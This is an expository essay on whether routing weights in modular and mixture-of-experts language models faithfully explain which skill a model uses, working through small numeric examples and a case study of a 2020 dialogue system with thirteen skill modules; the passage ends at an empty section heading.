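# Attention weights over skill modules as explanations of which capability a model uses

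## Attention over skill modules, and what would make it an explanation

A modular neural network divides part of its work among skill modules, separate sets of parameters that are each meant to supply one capability, such as writing a database query or making small talk. Another part of the network, the selector, uses the input to compute module weights, which set each module's share when the modules are combined. Researchers often plot these weights next to the model's answer, and readers take the plot as an explanation of which capability the model used. That interpretation combines several claims that need different evidence.

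A travel assistant asked to "find me a cheap two-star hotel" needs two skills, writing a database query and knowing that hotels have star ratings and price ranges. *Attention over Parameters for Dialogue Systems* (Madotto, Lin and colleagues, 2020) uses almost the same request to introduce a dialogue system with thirteen skill modules. The correct response in the paper's data is a line of SQL, the standard database language, that selects every cheap two-star hotel. This response has the skill labels SQL and hotel, which mark the skills it requires. In the next turn the assistant names a hotel it has found and offers to book a room, and that response has only the hotel label.

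### From scores to weights

The selector first gives every module a score. In the system of Madotto and colleagues, a small recurrent network condenses the dialogue so far into a single vector, each module has a vector of the same length (its key), and the score is the dot product of the two. Large language models usually make do with one trained matrix, which they multiply by the model's internal state to get all the scores at once. A function called softmax then turns the scores $s_1, \dots, s_r$ into weights:

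$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{r} e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose there are four modules, and their scores for the hotel request are 3 for SQL, 2 for hotel, 0 for restaurant and −1 for chit-chat. The exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4, 1.0 and 0.4. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.70, 0.26, 0.03 and 0.01.

The weights are always positive, sum to one, and depend only on the differences between the scores. Adding 10 to all four scores leaves the weights unchanged. So a weight of 0.70 for SQL shows only how its score compared with the others, and it could be just as high if none of the four modules suited the request.

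### How the weights enter the computation

There are three common designs. In output mixing, every module $E_i$ runs on the input $x$, and the network adds up the results in proportion to the weights:

$$y = \sum_i \alpha_i E_i(x)$$

Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, traces this design to work by Robert Jacobs and colleagues in 1991. Designs of this kind are called mixtures of experts. The modules are called "experts", and the selector is called a "router" or "gate".

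Parameter mixing averages the modules' parameters before any module runs. The network computes $\theta^* = \sum_i \alpha_i \theta_i$, where $\theta_i$ is the parameters of module $i$, and runs a single module with parameters $\theta^*$. Madotto and colleagues do this with whole decoders, the part of the network that writes the response, and save time by running one decoder instead of thirteen. For the hotel request, the network therefore runs a blend of the SQL and hotel modules, with small contributions from the others, and never runs either module by itself. Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023) point out in *Modular Deep Learning*, a survey of these architectures, that averaging parameters is equivalent to averaging outputs for linear modules but not for non-linear ones.

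Sparse routing also mixes outputs, but it runs only the few modules with the highest scores. Noam Shazeer and colleagues applied it to very large networks in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017). Their selector adds random noise to the scores, keeps the top $k$, and sets the rest to minus infinity, so those modules get a weight of exactly zero. Without the noise, $k = 2$ would give the hotel request weights of 0.73 on SQL and 0.27 on hotel. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, instead write the layer with a softmax over all the experts and no rescaling afterwards, which would leave the same two modules at 0.70 and 0.26.

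Sparse routing matters most in current practice. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes mixture of experts as the main way production systems separate running costs from model size. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria's *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) examines Command A+, an open-weights model from the company Cohere. The model has 128 experts and runs eight of them for each token (a word or a piece of one), plus a shared expert that runs regardless of the selector's output. The selector chooses again at each of the 32 layers, so a request of ten tokens can involve up to 2,560 weights, compared with thirteen for an entire response in Madotto and colleagues' dialogue system. The experts in Command A+ also have no names. Madotto and colleagues assigned a skill to each module in advance and trained the selector on the skill labels. When a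 model learns its routing without such labels, somebody has to find out afterwards what each expert does, if it does any one thing.

In all of these designs, the selector computes the weights before any module runs, so a weight is closer to a prediction of a module's usefulness than a record of it. Pfeiffer and colleagues describe an exception, AdapterFusion, which runs the modules first and computes the weights from their outputs.

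### Weights over words and weights over modules

Attention weights are better known as weights over input words. A network that classifies a sentence turns each word into a vector, gives each vector a weight and passes on the weighted sum. Drawn as a heat map over the sentence, the weights are taken to show which words mattered. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) point out that this assumes the weight at a position faithfully measures the importance of the word there. But in the networks they study, the vector at each position comes from a component that has read the whole sentence. The vector for "hotel", for example, may also hold information about "cheap" and "two-star", so its weight applies to the word in its context. Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether such heat maps explain a model's decisions.

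Module weights avoid that difficulty, at least under output mixing. The hotel module's output at a given layer comes from its own parameters and the layer's input, with nothing mixed in from the SQL module in that layer. The weight multiplies exactly that output, so setting it to zero removes the hotel module's computation from the sum. Unlike a weight over words, which is a coefficient on a piece of the input that the network has already processed, a module weight is a coefficient on a computation. The step from "this computation had a large coefficient" to "this computation produced the answer" therefore looks very short. Madotto and colleagues call their model "highly interpretable".

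### Favoured, effective, required

The step is longer than it looks, because readers use the same weight to answer three questions:

- Which module did the selector favour?
- Which module's computation changed the output?
- Which capability did the task require?

An investigator can answer only the question about the selector from the weight alone, because the weight is what the selector computed. They can also ask what in the input led to the choice. To answer that, *RouterInterp* (2026) proposes finding the patterns in a model's internal activity that most affect whether the router picks a given expert, then having a language model describe them. Even a good description of these patterns describes only the routing.

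Determining whether a module changed the output requires knowing what would have happened without it. Engmann and colleagues define this test precisely for sparse models. They replace one active expert's output with zero at one token and measure how much worse the model then predicts the next token. They separately measure how much the layer's output changes, because a change inside the network may not affect the prediction. In their terms, which come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, routing weights are observational evidence, while a claim about what a module contributes is a claim about an intervention. Salomone and colleagues make the same point about modularity in general, arguing that calling a group of experts a module for mathematics is a causal claim, which a record of which tokens went to which experts does not establish.

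The task's requirements depend on the request, the database and the people who wrote the labels, not on what happens inside the model. The labels SQL and hotel would be the same whatever the assistant replied. They also describe only one reference response. A human agent might reasonably have asked first which part of town the user preferred, which takes no query.

For the hotel request, the three answers may well agree: the weights are 0.70 on SQL and 0.26 on hotel, the query is correct, and both modules may be needed to produce it. But the same weights and query could also occur if the hotel module was trained on so many hotel queries that it can write them alone. Deleting the SQL module would then leave the query unchanged, even though the selector favoured that module and the task required SQL.

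Or suppose the restaurant module has the largest weight and the hotel query is still correct. Madotto and colleagues' system can copy words from its input, and the user's message contains both "cheap" and "hotel". A module that had learned only the general form of a query from restaurant examples might therefore still produce the right one.

The model can also fail. Suppose the selector puts 0.9 on the hotel module and the assistant asks which part of town the user wants. The weights are wrong according to the labels, which include SQL, but they may still be an entirely accurate account of how the model produced this reply.

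### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) provides the standard terms for this distinction. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model arrived at its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. The plot that shows the highest weights on SQL and hotel, for a query that the hotel module could have written alone, is plausible, but it is unfaithful if readers take it to mean that the SQL module was needed. The plot with 0.9 on hotel may be faithful, but it will look like an error to anyone who expected a query. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the program's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, since the judge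 has no way to notice that it is unfaithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human-provided labels in any test of faithfulness, because labels express what the model should do, and an explanation has to work for wrong answers as well as right ones. Agreement between module weights and skill labels is therefore evidence that the selector does its job and that the plot will look sensible, but it doesn't show that the weights are a faithful explanation. If the designers trained the selector on those labels, agreement is what they trained it to produce. Jacovi and Goldberg also write that "Inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise," so a network with a module named "hotel" has to pass the same tests as any other.

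They would also stop judging explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. Every explanation leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or range of inputs. For example, module weights could be a good guide to which capability the assistant uses when it writes queries, but a poor one when it chats.

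Any such verdict is indirect, because nobody has a record of the model's true reasoning to compare with the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers studying language models therefore rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) breaks such tests down into the inputs they compare, how they assess the model's responses and how they combine the assessments. It finds that tests that differ in these choices can rank the same explanations differently.

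### Removal and forcing

An experimenter can intervene on modules directly by removal or by forcing. Removal, also called ablation, means deleting a module's contribution and measuring how the output changes, which tests whether the module was needed. Forcing means setting the weights by hand so that a chosen module runs whatever the selector computed, which tests whether that module is enough to produce the behavior. Madotto and colleagues use forcing when they switch skills on and off for one fixed dialogue and collect the different replies.

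An expert can be removed in more than one way. Engmann and colleagues replace its output with zero and leave the other weights unchanged. Salomone and colleagues set its score to minus infinity before the selector chooses, so another expert takes its place and the weights adjust. In the hotel example with two active modules, zeroing SQL leaves the hotel module at 0.27, while masking SQL brings in the restaurant module at 0.12 and raises hotel to 0.88. A model could keep working under one intervention and fail under the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, also mention substituting the component's average value over a dataset, on the ground that zero has no special meaning for a network.

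Whether a module is needed is independent of whether it is enough. Heimersheim and Nanda show why with two small circuits, which also apply to the hotel request. If the query needs both the SQL module and the hotel module, removing either one prevents the query, and forcing either one alone does not produce it. If each module can write the query by itself, forcing either one produces it, and removing either one changes nothing. An experimenter who only removed modules one at a time would conclude in the second case that neither mattered. Trained networks do contain such redundancy, including backup components that take over when the usual component is disabled.

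Suppose, for example, that the assistant writes a query whenever some internal score exceeds 1, and that the SQL and hotel modules each add 2 to it. Either module alone is enough, so if one is removed, the score falls from 4 to 2 and the assistant still writes the query. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves a general version for an idealised network whose components add their contributions to a running sum. Copying in a component's value from a run on another input shifts the decision score by the difference between its contributions in the two runs, while deleting the component shifts the score by its whole contribution in the current run. Neither shift limits the size of the other, and Khemais constructs cases in which copying any single component flips the decision but no single deletion does.

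Forcing is also incomplete evidence, because it puts the network in a state that the selector did not choose and may never choose. A hotel module that writes the correct query when it runs alone could have produced the answer, but in the ordinary run, with a weight of 0.26 beside an SQL module at 0.70, it may have contributed almost nothing.

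## What the weights determine mathematically, and what they leave open

A module's contribution depends on its output as well as its weight. Under output mixing, the result is $y = \sum_i \alpha_i f_i(x)$, so module $i$ contributes $\alpha_i f_i(x)$. Softmax weights are never negative, so whether a module raises or lowers the result depends on the sign of its output, which the weight doesn't show.

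### A small weight with a decisive contribution

Suppose the travel assistant chooses between writing a database query and giving a plain reply based on one number, the query's score minus the reply's. It writes a query if this margin is positive. For this request, the selector gives the hotel module a weight of 0.6, chit-chat 0.3 and SQL 0.1. The hotel module outputs 0.5, chit-chat −2 and SQL 8. Multiplying each output by its weight gives contributions of 0.3, −0.6 and 0.8, which add up to 0.5, so the assistant writes the query.

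Deleting the SQL module's term leaves −0.3, so the assistant gives a plain reply instead of writing the query. It would still write the query without the hotel module's term, since the remaining sum is 0.2, even though the hotel module's weight is six times the SQL module's. Ranking the modules by the size of their contributions exactly reverses the ranking by weight.

Real modules output vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers, but similar arithmetic applies at the end of a language model. The model scores each candidate word by taking the dot product of its final vector with a vector for that word. Let $u$ be the vector for the query's first word minus the vector for the reply's first word. A module in the last layer then adds roughly $\alpha_i\, u \cdot f_i(x)$ to the margin. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) uses this kind of calculation, called direct logit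 attribution, to measure how much an expert adds to the score of a chosen word. The result is approximate because the method substitutes a linear step for the non-linear normalisation that the model applies to its final vector before scoring. For modules in earlier layers, the method also leaves out whatever later layers do with their output.

The weight $\alpha_i$ is exactly how much $y$ would rise if module $i$'s output rose by one unit and everything else stayed fixed. In this sense, *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* (Veselý and Jitaru, 2026) is right that a larger weight gives an expert more influence on the combined output. Inferring contributions from the weights also requires an assumption about the size of the outputs. If no output is more than $c$ times as large as another, a module with more than $c$ times another's weight also makes the larger contribution.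 In the example, the SQL module has one sixth of the hotel module's weight but contributes more because its output is 16 times as large. A developer can check the assumption by measuring the outputs, but a reader who sees only the plot can't.

A weight of exactly zero needs no further check, because the module then contributes nothing to the combined output. Under sparse routing, which modules get a weight above zero may matter more than the exact values. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports a test on a model that runs eight experts per token. Keeping the selector's eight choices but discarding their weights raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 49.7% on Wikipedia articles. Sampling the experts from the selector's distribution, instead of taking the top eight, raised it by 310%.

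### Removal when the other weights are rescaled

After the deletion of the hotel term, the remaining weights sum to only 0.4. Many models would rescale them to sum to one. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, a paper on shrinking language models by deleting experts, divide each remaining weight by $1-\alpha_i$. The output without module $i$ is then

$$y^{(-i)} = \sum_{k \neq i} \frac{\alpha_k}{1-\alpha_i} f_k(x) = \frac{y - \alpha_i f_i(x)}{1-\alpha_i}$$

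and subtracting $y$ gives the effect of the removal:

$$y^{(-i)} - y = \frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,\bigl(y - f_i(x)\bigr)$$

For the hotel module, the fraction is 1.5, but the bracket is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Removing this module changes nothing, even though it has the largest weight, because its output equals the mix.

| Module removed | Weight | Output | Contribution | Margin, other weights unchanged | Margin, other weights rescaled |
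|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hotel | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Chit-chat | 0.3 | −2 | −0.6 | 1.1 | 1.57 |
| SQL | 0.1 | 8 | 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.33 |

The fraction grows quickly, to 9 for a weight of 0.9 and 99 for a weight of 0.99. Removing a heavily weighted module need not have a large effect, though, because a heavy weight also pulls $y$ towards the module's own output and shrinks the bracket. Let $m_i$ be the rescaled mix of all the other modules. Then $y = \alpha_i f_i + (1-\alpha_i)m_i$, and the effect of removal simplifies to $\alpha_i(m_i - f_i)$. The effect therefore depends on both the weight and the gap between what the other modules would have produced and what this one did produce, but the plot shows only the weight.

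In the table, deleting a term has the same effect on the answer with or without rescaling, since rescaling only multiplies the margin by a positive number. The results can differ when something else also contributes to the margin. In most language models each layer adds its output to a running total, so suppose the rest of the network contributes −0.3. The full margin is then 0.2, and the assistant writes the query. Deleting the hotel term without rescaling lowers the margin to −0.1, so the assistant gives a plain reply. With rescaling, the margin stays at 0.2 and the assistant still writes the query.

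Sparse routing complicates the sum further, because when an expert is removed, another takes its place. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, split the exact change in a layer's output into the lost contribution $\alpha_i f_i(x)$ and a remainder, which covers the rescaling of the surviving experts and the replacement's output. If the replacement's output is close to the removed expert's, the layer's output barely changes.

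### Redundancy and cancellation

A module is redundant on a given input when the others would have produced the same result without it. In the simplest case, one module duplicates another. If the restaurant module outputs exactly what the hotel module does, only the sum of their weights affects the answer, so any split of a combined weight of 0.7 would give the same result. Likewise, in Lasby and colleagues' analysis of merging two experts, fixing the ratio between their weights causes an error proportional to the squared difference between their outputs, so the error is zero where the outputs agree.

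Removing a module can leave the output unchanged even when no other module has the same capability. In the example, the hotel module outputs 0.5, chit-chat outputs −2 and SQL outputs 8. When the hotel module is removed, the rescaled mix of the other two is (−0.6 + 0.8)/0.4, which also equals 0.5. This match is a coincidence and may disappear at the next word, where the modules' outputs may differ.

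The match arises because the contributions of chit-chat (−0.6) and SQL (0.8) mostly cancel, summing to 0.2. If both modules are removed and the hotel module takes all the weight, the margin stays at 0.5. But removing chit-chat alone raises the margin by 1.07 and removing SQL alone lowers it by 0.83, so testing modules one at a time would not predict the result of removing the pair.

Cancellation also makes it hard to divide the credit among the modules. As percentages of the total, the contributions are 60% for hotel, −120% for chit-chat and 160% for SQL. If the weight and total aren't zero, a module's percentage equals its weight only when its output equals the total, as the hotel module's does. All the weights would equal these percentages only if every module gave the same output, and then the weights would make no difference to the answer.

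Accuracy can likewise be a property of the mix rather than of any single module. Veselý and Jitaru use a standard identity for squared error, in which the error of the mix equals the weighted average of the modules' errors minus the weighted average of their squared distances from the mix. If the correct margin was 1, the modules' errors average 7.75, their squared distances from the mix average 7.5, and the error of the mix is 0.25. Most of the accuracy comes from errors that offset each other, and no single module's capability accounts for it.

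Researchers who delete experts to save memory have started to consider how experts combine. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) lets an expert's value change with the set of experts that remain, so redundant experts lose value and complementary ones keep it. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) scores every pair of experts by the product of the sizes of their contributions, averaged over the tokens that use both. In GLM-4.5-Air, which has 128 experts per layer, these pair scores were on average 33% as large as the scores for single experts. Because a product of sizes is never negative, a high pair score shows that both experts contributed heavily to the same tokens, but not whether their contributions cancelled. For chit-chat and SQL, the sizes add up to 1.4, but the joint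 contribution is 0.2. The pair score suits Tseng and colleagues, who need an upper limit on the damage from deletion, but it doesn't explain a particular answer.

### Parameter mixing leaves no separate contributions

Because parameter mixing runs a single blended module, there is no sum of outputs to split. A module with only two parameters is enough to show the consequence. Let

$$f(x) = v \cdot \max(0, wx)$$

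so that $w$ turns the input into a hidden value and $v$ turns the hidden value into an output. Take $x = 1$. Module A has $w=2$ and $v=0$. It computes a hidden value of 2 and multiplies it by zero. Module B has $w=0$ and $v=2$, so its hidden value is already zero. Each module alone outputs 0. Their equal average has $w=1$ and $v=1$, and it outputs 1.

Multiplying out the blended parameters shows where the 1 comes from:

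$$(\alpha_A v_A + \alpha_B v_B)(\alpha_A w_A + \alpha_B w_B) = \alpha_A^2 v_A w_A + \alpha_B^2 v_B w_B + \alpha_A\alpha_B(v_A w_B + v_B w_A)$$

The terms that involve only A or only B are zero. The whole output comes from $\alpha_A\alpha_B v_B w_A$. This term belongs to neither module because it multiplies B's output parameter by A's input parameter.

No rule can solve this problem by giving each module a share that depends only on the module, its weight and the input, if the shares must always add up to the output. Blending A equally with a copy of itself gives A, which outputs 0, so the two equal shares must each be 0. The same argument gives B a share of 0 at a weight of one half. The shares in an equal blend of A and B would then add up to 0, but that blend outputs 1. An analyst could still credit each module with half of the output, but that would be a convention, not a measurement of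 what each module did.

The weights still affect the output, but giving a module more weight can reduce the output, contrary to what a bar chart suggests. If A has weight $\alpha$ and B has $1-\alpha$, the output is $4\alpha(1-\alpha)$. Raising A's weight from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the output from 1 to 0.36, and raising it to 1 reduces the output to zero. The effect of removing a module is also still well defined. Starting from equal weights, removing either module and giving the other all the weight lowers the output by 1. But the two effects add up to twice the output, so they can't serve as shares of it either.

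The decoders of Madotto and colleagues have the same problem, although it doesn't arise in their proof that blending saves computation, because the proof treats each module as linear plus a constant. For smooth non-linear modules, the gap between the blend's output and the weighted sum of the modules' outputs shrinks roughly with the square of the differences between their parameters. The contribution formula may therefore be a fair approximation for modules that started as copies of one network and changed only a little in training. Developers can check this by running the modules separately and comparing the weighted sum of their outputs with the blend's output.

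### Other weights and other names for the same answer

In the margin example, a weight of 1 on the hotel module would also give exactly 0.5, and so would weights of 0.75 on chit-chat, 0.25 on SQL and 0 on hotel. Someone reading a plot of the weights would attribute the whole margin to the hotel module in the first case and none of it in the second, even though the query and margin are the same.

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) proves that, in attention over words, the output doesn't determine the weights when there are more weights than the rank of the matrix of vectors being mixed (the number of independent directions among them). *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) adds that this is a real problem for relatively long inputs, where infinitely many sets of weights can produce the same prediction. It is less of a problem for modules. Eight active experts that each output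 thousands of numbers will usually point in eight independent directions, so the layer's full output vector determines their weights. The final choice between a query and a reply doesn't determine them, because it contains far less information.

Many sets of weights can produce the same answer to one input, but a model's behaviour over all inputs constrains the weights much more. In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) study a single layer that runs every expert and computes its scores linearly. They prove that if two such layers give the same output on every input, they contain the same experts and compute the same weights for them, apart from the order of the experts. The theorem assumes that no two experts in a layer compute the same function and that the differences between the selector's parameter vectors are all distinct.

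A module's position doesn't indicate its capability, because modules can be reordered without changing the model's outputs. If we swap the parameters of modules 1 and 2, along with the parts of the selector that compute their scores, the sum has the same terms in a different order and every output stays the same. But the bar labelled "module 1" now shows the weight of what used to be module 2. A module's name therefore has to be based on skill labels or tests.

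Skill labels break the symmetry between modules. Madotto and colleagues penalise the selector when its score at the SQL position disagrees with the label, so exchanging the SQL and hotel modules would increase the penalty. This penalty trains the selector but not the decoders' own parameters, which are trained only on the error in the response. The labels therefore attach the name "SQL" directly to the weight, but it remains to be tested whether the corresponding decoder holds the ability to write queries.

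When routing is sparse, tests of what an expert does can also mislead. Tran and colleagues note that an expert can compute anything on inputs for which the selector never picks it, without changing the model's output. A name for the expert based on those inputs would describe something the model never uses.

### Correcting the weights by the size of the output

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposes a correction for attention over words that also applies directly to modules. Attention adds up weighted vectors, so the correction uses the length, or norm, of each weighted vector, $\lVert \alpha f(x) \rVert$, instead of the weight alone, and a large weight on a tiny vector counts for little.

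Kobayashi and colleagues tested this on BERT, a language model from Google. Earlier studies had found that BERT puts very large weights on the marker that separates two passages, which seemed odd because the marker has so little content. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors at the marker tend to be short where the weights are large, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so the marker contributes little. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. The softmax makes the weights sum to one even when there is no useful information to collect, and putting weight on the marker seems to be harmless.

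A selector over modules must also put its weight somewhere, and a chit-chat module with a large weight and an output near zero would contribute almost nothing. Herbst and colleagues likewise note that selecting an expert only gives it the opportunity to process a token. They therefore use $\alpha_i\lVert f_i(x)\rVert$ to find the passages on which an expert is most active. In the margin example, this measure gives 0.3 for hotel, 0.6 for chit-chat and 0.8 for SQL, correctly ranking SQL, the decisive module, first.

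The effect of correcting for output size depends on the model. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) compared weights with output norms in three models. In Mixtral, the selected experts usually had the largest outputs, so the correction would mostly reinforce the ranking by weight. The link was less obvious in DeepSeek and absent in Grok, where the correction could change the ranking more.

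There is also evidence that the corrected measure approximates how removing an expert changes a layer's output. Liu and colleagues summed the measure for each expert over about half a million tokens and compared the ranking with one based on the exact change, including rescaling and replacement. The experts selected for deletion were mostly the same under both rankings, with an overlap of around 0.95 or more in most cases and above 0.85 in the worst. But both totals cover the same tokens, so an expert that the selector rarely chooses will score low on both. The rankings can therefore agree even if the measure is far off on a single token, and explaining one answer requires accuracy on individual tokens.

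The correction accounts for each vector's size but not its direction. In the example, it ranks chit-chat above hotel, although chit-chat lowered the margin and hotel raised it. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, raise this objection for words and propose scoring each weighted vector by how close it lies to the total. Applied to the three modules, their formula gives 60% to hotel, 40% to SQL and nothing to chit-chat. This accounts for the sign, but SQL's contribution of 0.8 overshoots the total of 0.5, so hotel ranks first again even though SQL is still the only module whose deletion flips the answer.

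Neither measure detects redundancy. Both give the hotel module a substantial score, and removing it with rescaling has no effect.

Both also leave out what the network does after the mix. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) extended the norm measurement to the running total and the normalisation step around BERT's attention. Judged by weights alone, 97% of a word's new vector came from other words. The extended measurement put the figure at 19%, because most of the vector carried over from the previous layer. Module weights have the same limitation because they sum to one in every layer, however little the layer adds to the running total. A weight of 0.7 in one layer can therefore correspond to a smaller change than a weight of 0.1 in another. Engmann and colleagues found that the weights tracked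 the size of changes in the running total much better than their effect on the prediction.

With parameter mixing, there are no individual module outputs to measure for the correction, because the modules never run separately. An analyst could run each one alone and record the size of its output, but that size would be zero for both module A and module B.

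## Reading the weights in a dialogue system with thirteen skills

Attention over Parameters, the 2020 dialogue system of Madotto and colleagues, is early work on a small model, with 300 numbers per word and a single decoder layer, trained on one consumer graphics card. But Madotto and colleagues named the modules before training, plotted the weights for several responses, and reported the plots that looked wrong as well as those that looked right. Madotto's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Taming the Beast*, repeats the results and the interpretation of the plots.

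### The system and its data

Two of the thirteen decoders are for database commands: SQL looks up records and BOOK makes reservations. Ten are for domains: taxis, police, restaurants, hospitals, hotels, attractions, trains, navigation, weather and schedules. The last is for chit-chat. Madotto and colleagues combined training data from three public collections: 8,438 dialogues about travel and local services from MultiWOZ, 2,425 with an in-car assistant from Stanford Multi-domain Dialogue, and 12,875 from Persona-Chat, in which pairs of people chat in character from short descriptions. Together these yield 154,768 training examples.

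An encoder reads the dialogue so far and any records that an earlier command returned, and the selector computes one set of weights from the encoder's output. The network blends the decoders using these weights and uses the same blend for every word of the response. A command that looks up cheap hotels opens with general SQL syntax and ends with details specific to hotels, but the same thirteen weights apply to both parts. The weights therefore cannot show whether the SQL module mattered most for the syntax and the hotel module for the details.

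The plot shows no weight for the encoder, an extra neural layer after the blended decoder, the output layer, or a mechanism that copies words from the input, because all the skills share these components.

The skill labels have a less direct origin than their names suggest, because the original MultiWOZ dialogues contain no SQL. One crowdworker played the user, while another played the assistant, searched a database through a graphical interface and recorded what the user wanted. Madotto and colleagues turned changes in these records into commands and used tags on the assistant's replies to decide where to insert them. A reply tagged as giving information or a recommendation triggered a command only if the records had changed since the previous turn and the same command had not appeared before.

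Both kinds of annotation contain errors. In *MultiWOZ 2.1*, Eric, Goel and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers redo the records of what users wanted. The corrections changed over 32% of the records, across 40% of turns. In one dialogue, a request for Turkish food was originally recorded a turn late. In another, the record of a question about the Cambridge Belfry hotel included a spurious attraction called "belf" as well as the hotel's name. *MultiWOZ 2.3* (2020) also corrects the tags on replies, and attributes the inconsistencies to annotators who interpreted the dialogues differently. A late record can delay a command, so a selector that favours SQL at the right moment may disagree with the label. Madotto and colleagues checked their conversion by hand and found it effective, but acknowledge that noise in the tags carries over into their data.

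### Two functions of the same scores

In training, the network minimises the sum of two losses. One penalises errors in the response. The other, the label loss, compares each module's score $s_j$ with its skill label $v_j$, which is 1 if the response requires the skill and 0 if it doesn't:

$$L_{\text{label}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{13}\bigl[v_j\log\sigma(s_j)+(1-v_j)\log(1-\sigma(s_j))\bigr], \qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

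The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns each score into a number between 0 and 1, regardless of the other scores. The label loss therefore treats the thirteen labels as separate yes-or-no questions, and the answer can be yes for several of them. The weights in the plot come from a softmax over the same scores, so they sum to one, and one module's weight can rise only if the weight of at least one other falls.

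Suppose a response requires SQL and train, and the other eleven modules have scores too low to matter:

| SQL score | Train score | Sigmoid values | Weights in the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.8 | 0.998 and 0.978 | 0.90 and 0.10 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.993 and 0.993 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 1 | −1.2 | 0.73 and 0.23 | 0.90 and 0.10 |

If the scores for SQL and train are 6 and 3.8, the sigmoids mark both skills as almost certainly present, but a heat map of the weights would show a dark cell for SQL and a pale one for train. Scores of 1 and −1.2 give the same heat map, although the sigmoid for train is now well below one half. A pale cell therefore doesn't show whether the selector has marked that skill as present. Plotting the sigmoid values next to the weights would distinguish the two cases.

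The label loss also has little influence on the balance between two skills that are both present. At scores of 6 and 3.8, the penalties for the two labels are only about 0.002 and 0.022, so the label loss would barely fall if the train score rose to match the SQL score. The response loss depends on the softmax weights, so it can still shift the balance. The labels mostly determine which modules get high scores, while the relative weights of those modules may reflect which blends produced better responses. Since nobody specified that balance in advance, it may be more informative than the agreement with the labels, though it could also be left over from random initialization.

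The method in *DLLG* (2026) trains weights towards a different target. It combines several language models and labels each one 1 or 0 for each training question, depending on whether its own answer was correct. Training pulls the weights towards these labels, so a high weight predicts that the model can answer the question alone. The labels of Madotto and colleagues don't depend on whether a module answers correctly, and would be the same if the SQL decoder had learned nothing. But even a correctness label describes only how a model performs alone, not what it adds to a mix.

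### Weights that match the labels

Madotto and colleagues' figure shows the user's last message, the reference response and the system's response, along with the thirteen weights, which appear as shaded cells without printed values. Madotto's thesis explains that the figure leaves out the full input because of its length. The selector reads that whole input, so the figure omits most of the information that could explain the selector's choice.

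In the first example, the shading matches the labels. From this and other examples, Madotto and colleagues conclude that the system learns to focus on SQL and BOOK when it needs to issue a command.

The agreement does show that the selector can recognise when a command is due, but a separate classifier could do that too. *GEM* (2026), for example, presents a system for tracking what a user has asked for. Its classifier identifies the active domains in each turn, and the system chooses between two expert models based on these domains and the models' accuracies. An output of "hotel" from the classifier describes the conversation and doesn't identify the model that answered.

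The weights in Attention over Parameters both classify the input and determine how the decoders' parameters are blended. If SQL has a weight near one, the decoder that runs is nearly identical to the SQL decoder. This makes the weights a stronger basis for an explanation than a topic label. But a high weight doesn't establish that the ability to write queries resides in that decoder, because the shared layers also process every query in the training data.

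### A booking weight where the reference asks a question

In another case, the selector puts too much weight on BOOK, according to the labels. The reference response offers to help and asks when the user would like to leave the hotel. Madotto and colleagues count the weight on BOOK as a false positive but call it "almost correct", since a booking command could also be a valid response.

The supposed error depends on what one crowdworker happened to type. If the system did issue a booking command, the weight on BOOK was a good guide to its behaviour, and the system and the crowdworker just continued the dialogue differently. Booking at that point was sensible only if the user had already given a departure or arrival time, because a taxi booking would be incomplete without one.

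If the system asked a question despite the high weight on BOOK, the weight would be a poor guide to its behaviour. A decoder made mostly of booking parameters would have produced ordinary conversation, either because the BOOK module can do more than its name suggests or because other parts of the network produced the question.

The label could also be wrong. If the crowdworker's reply were missing a tag, the conversion rule would not insert a command where one belonged. Correcting the tag would then reclassify the false positive as a correct weight, without any change to the network.

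### Hotel and restaurant weights in a taxi request

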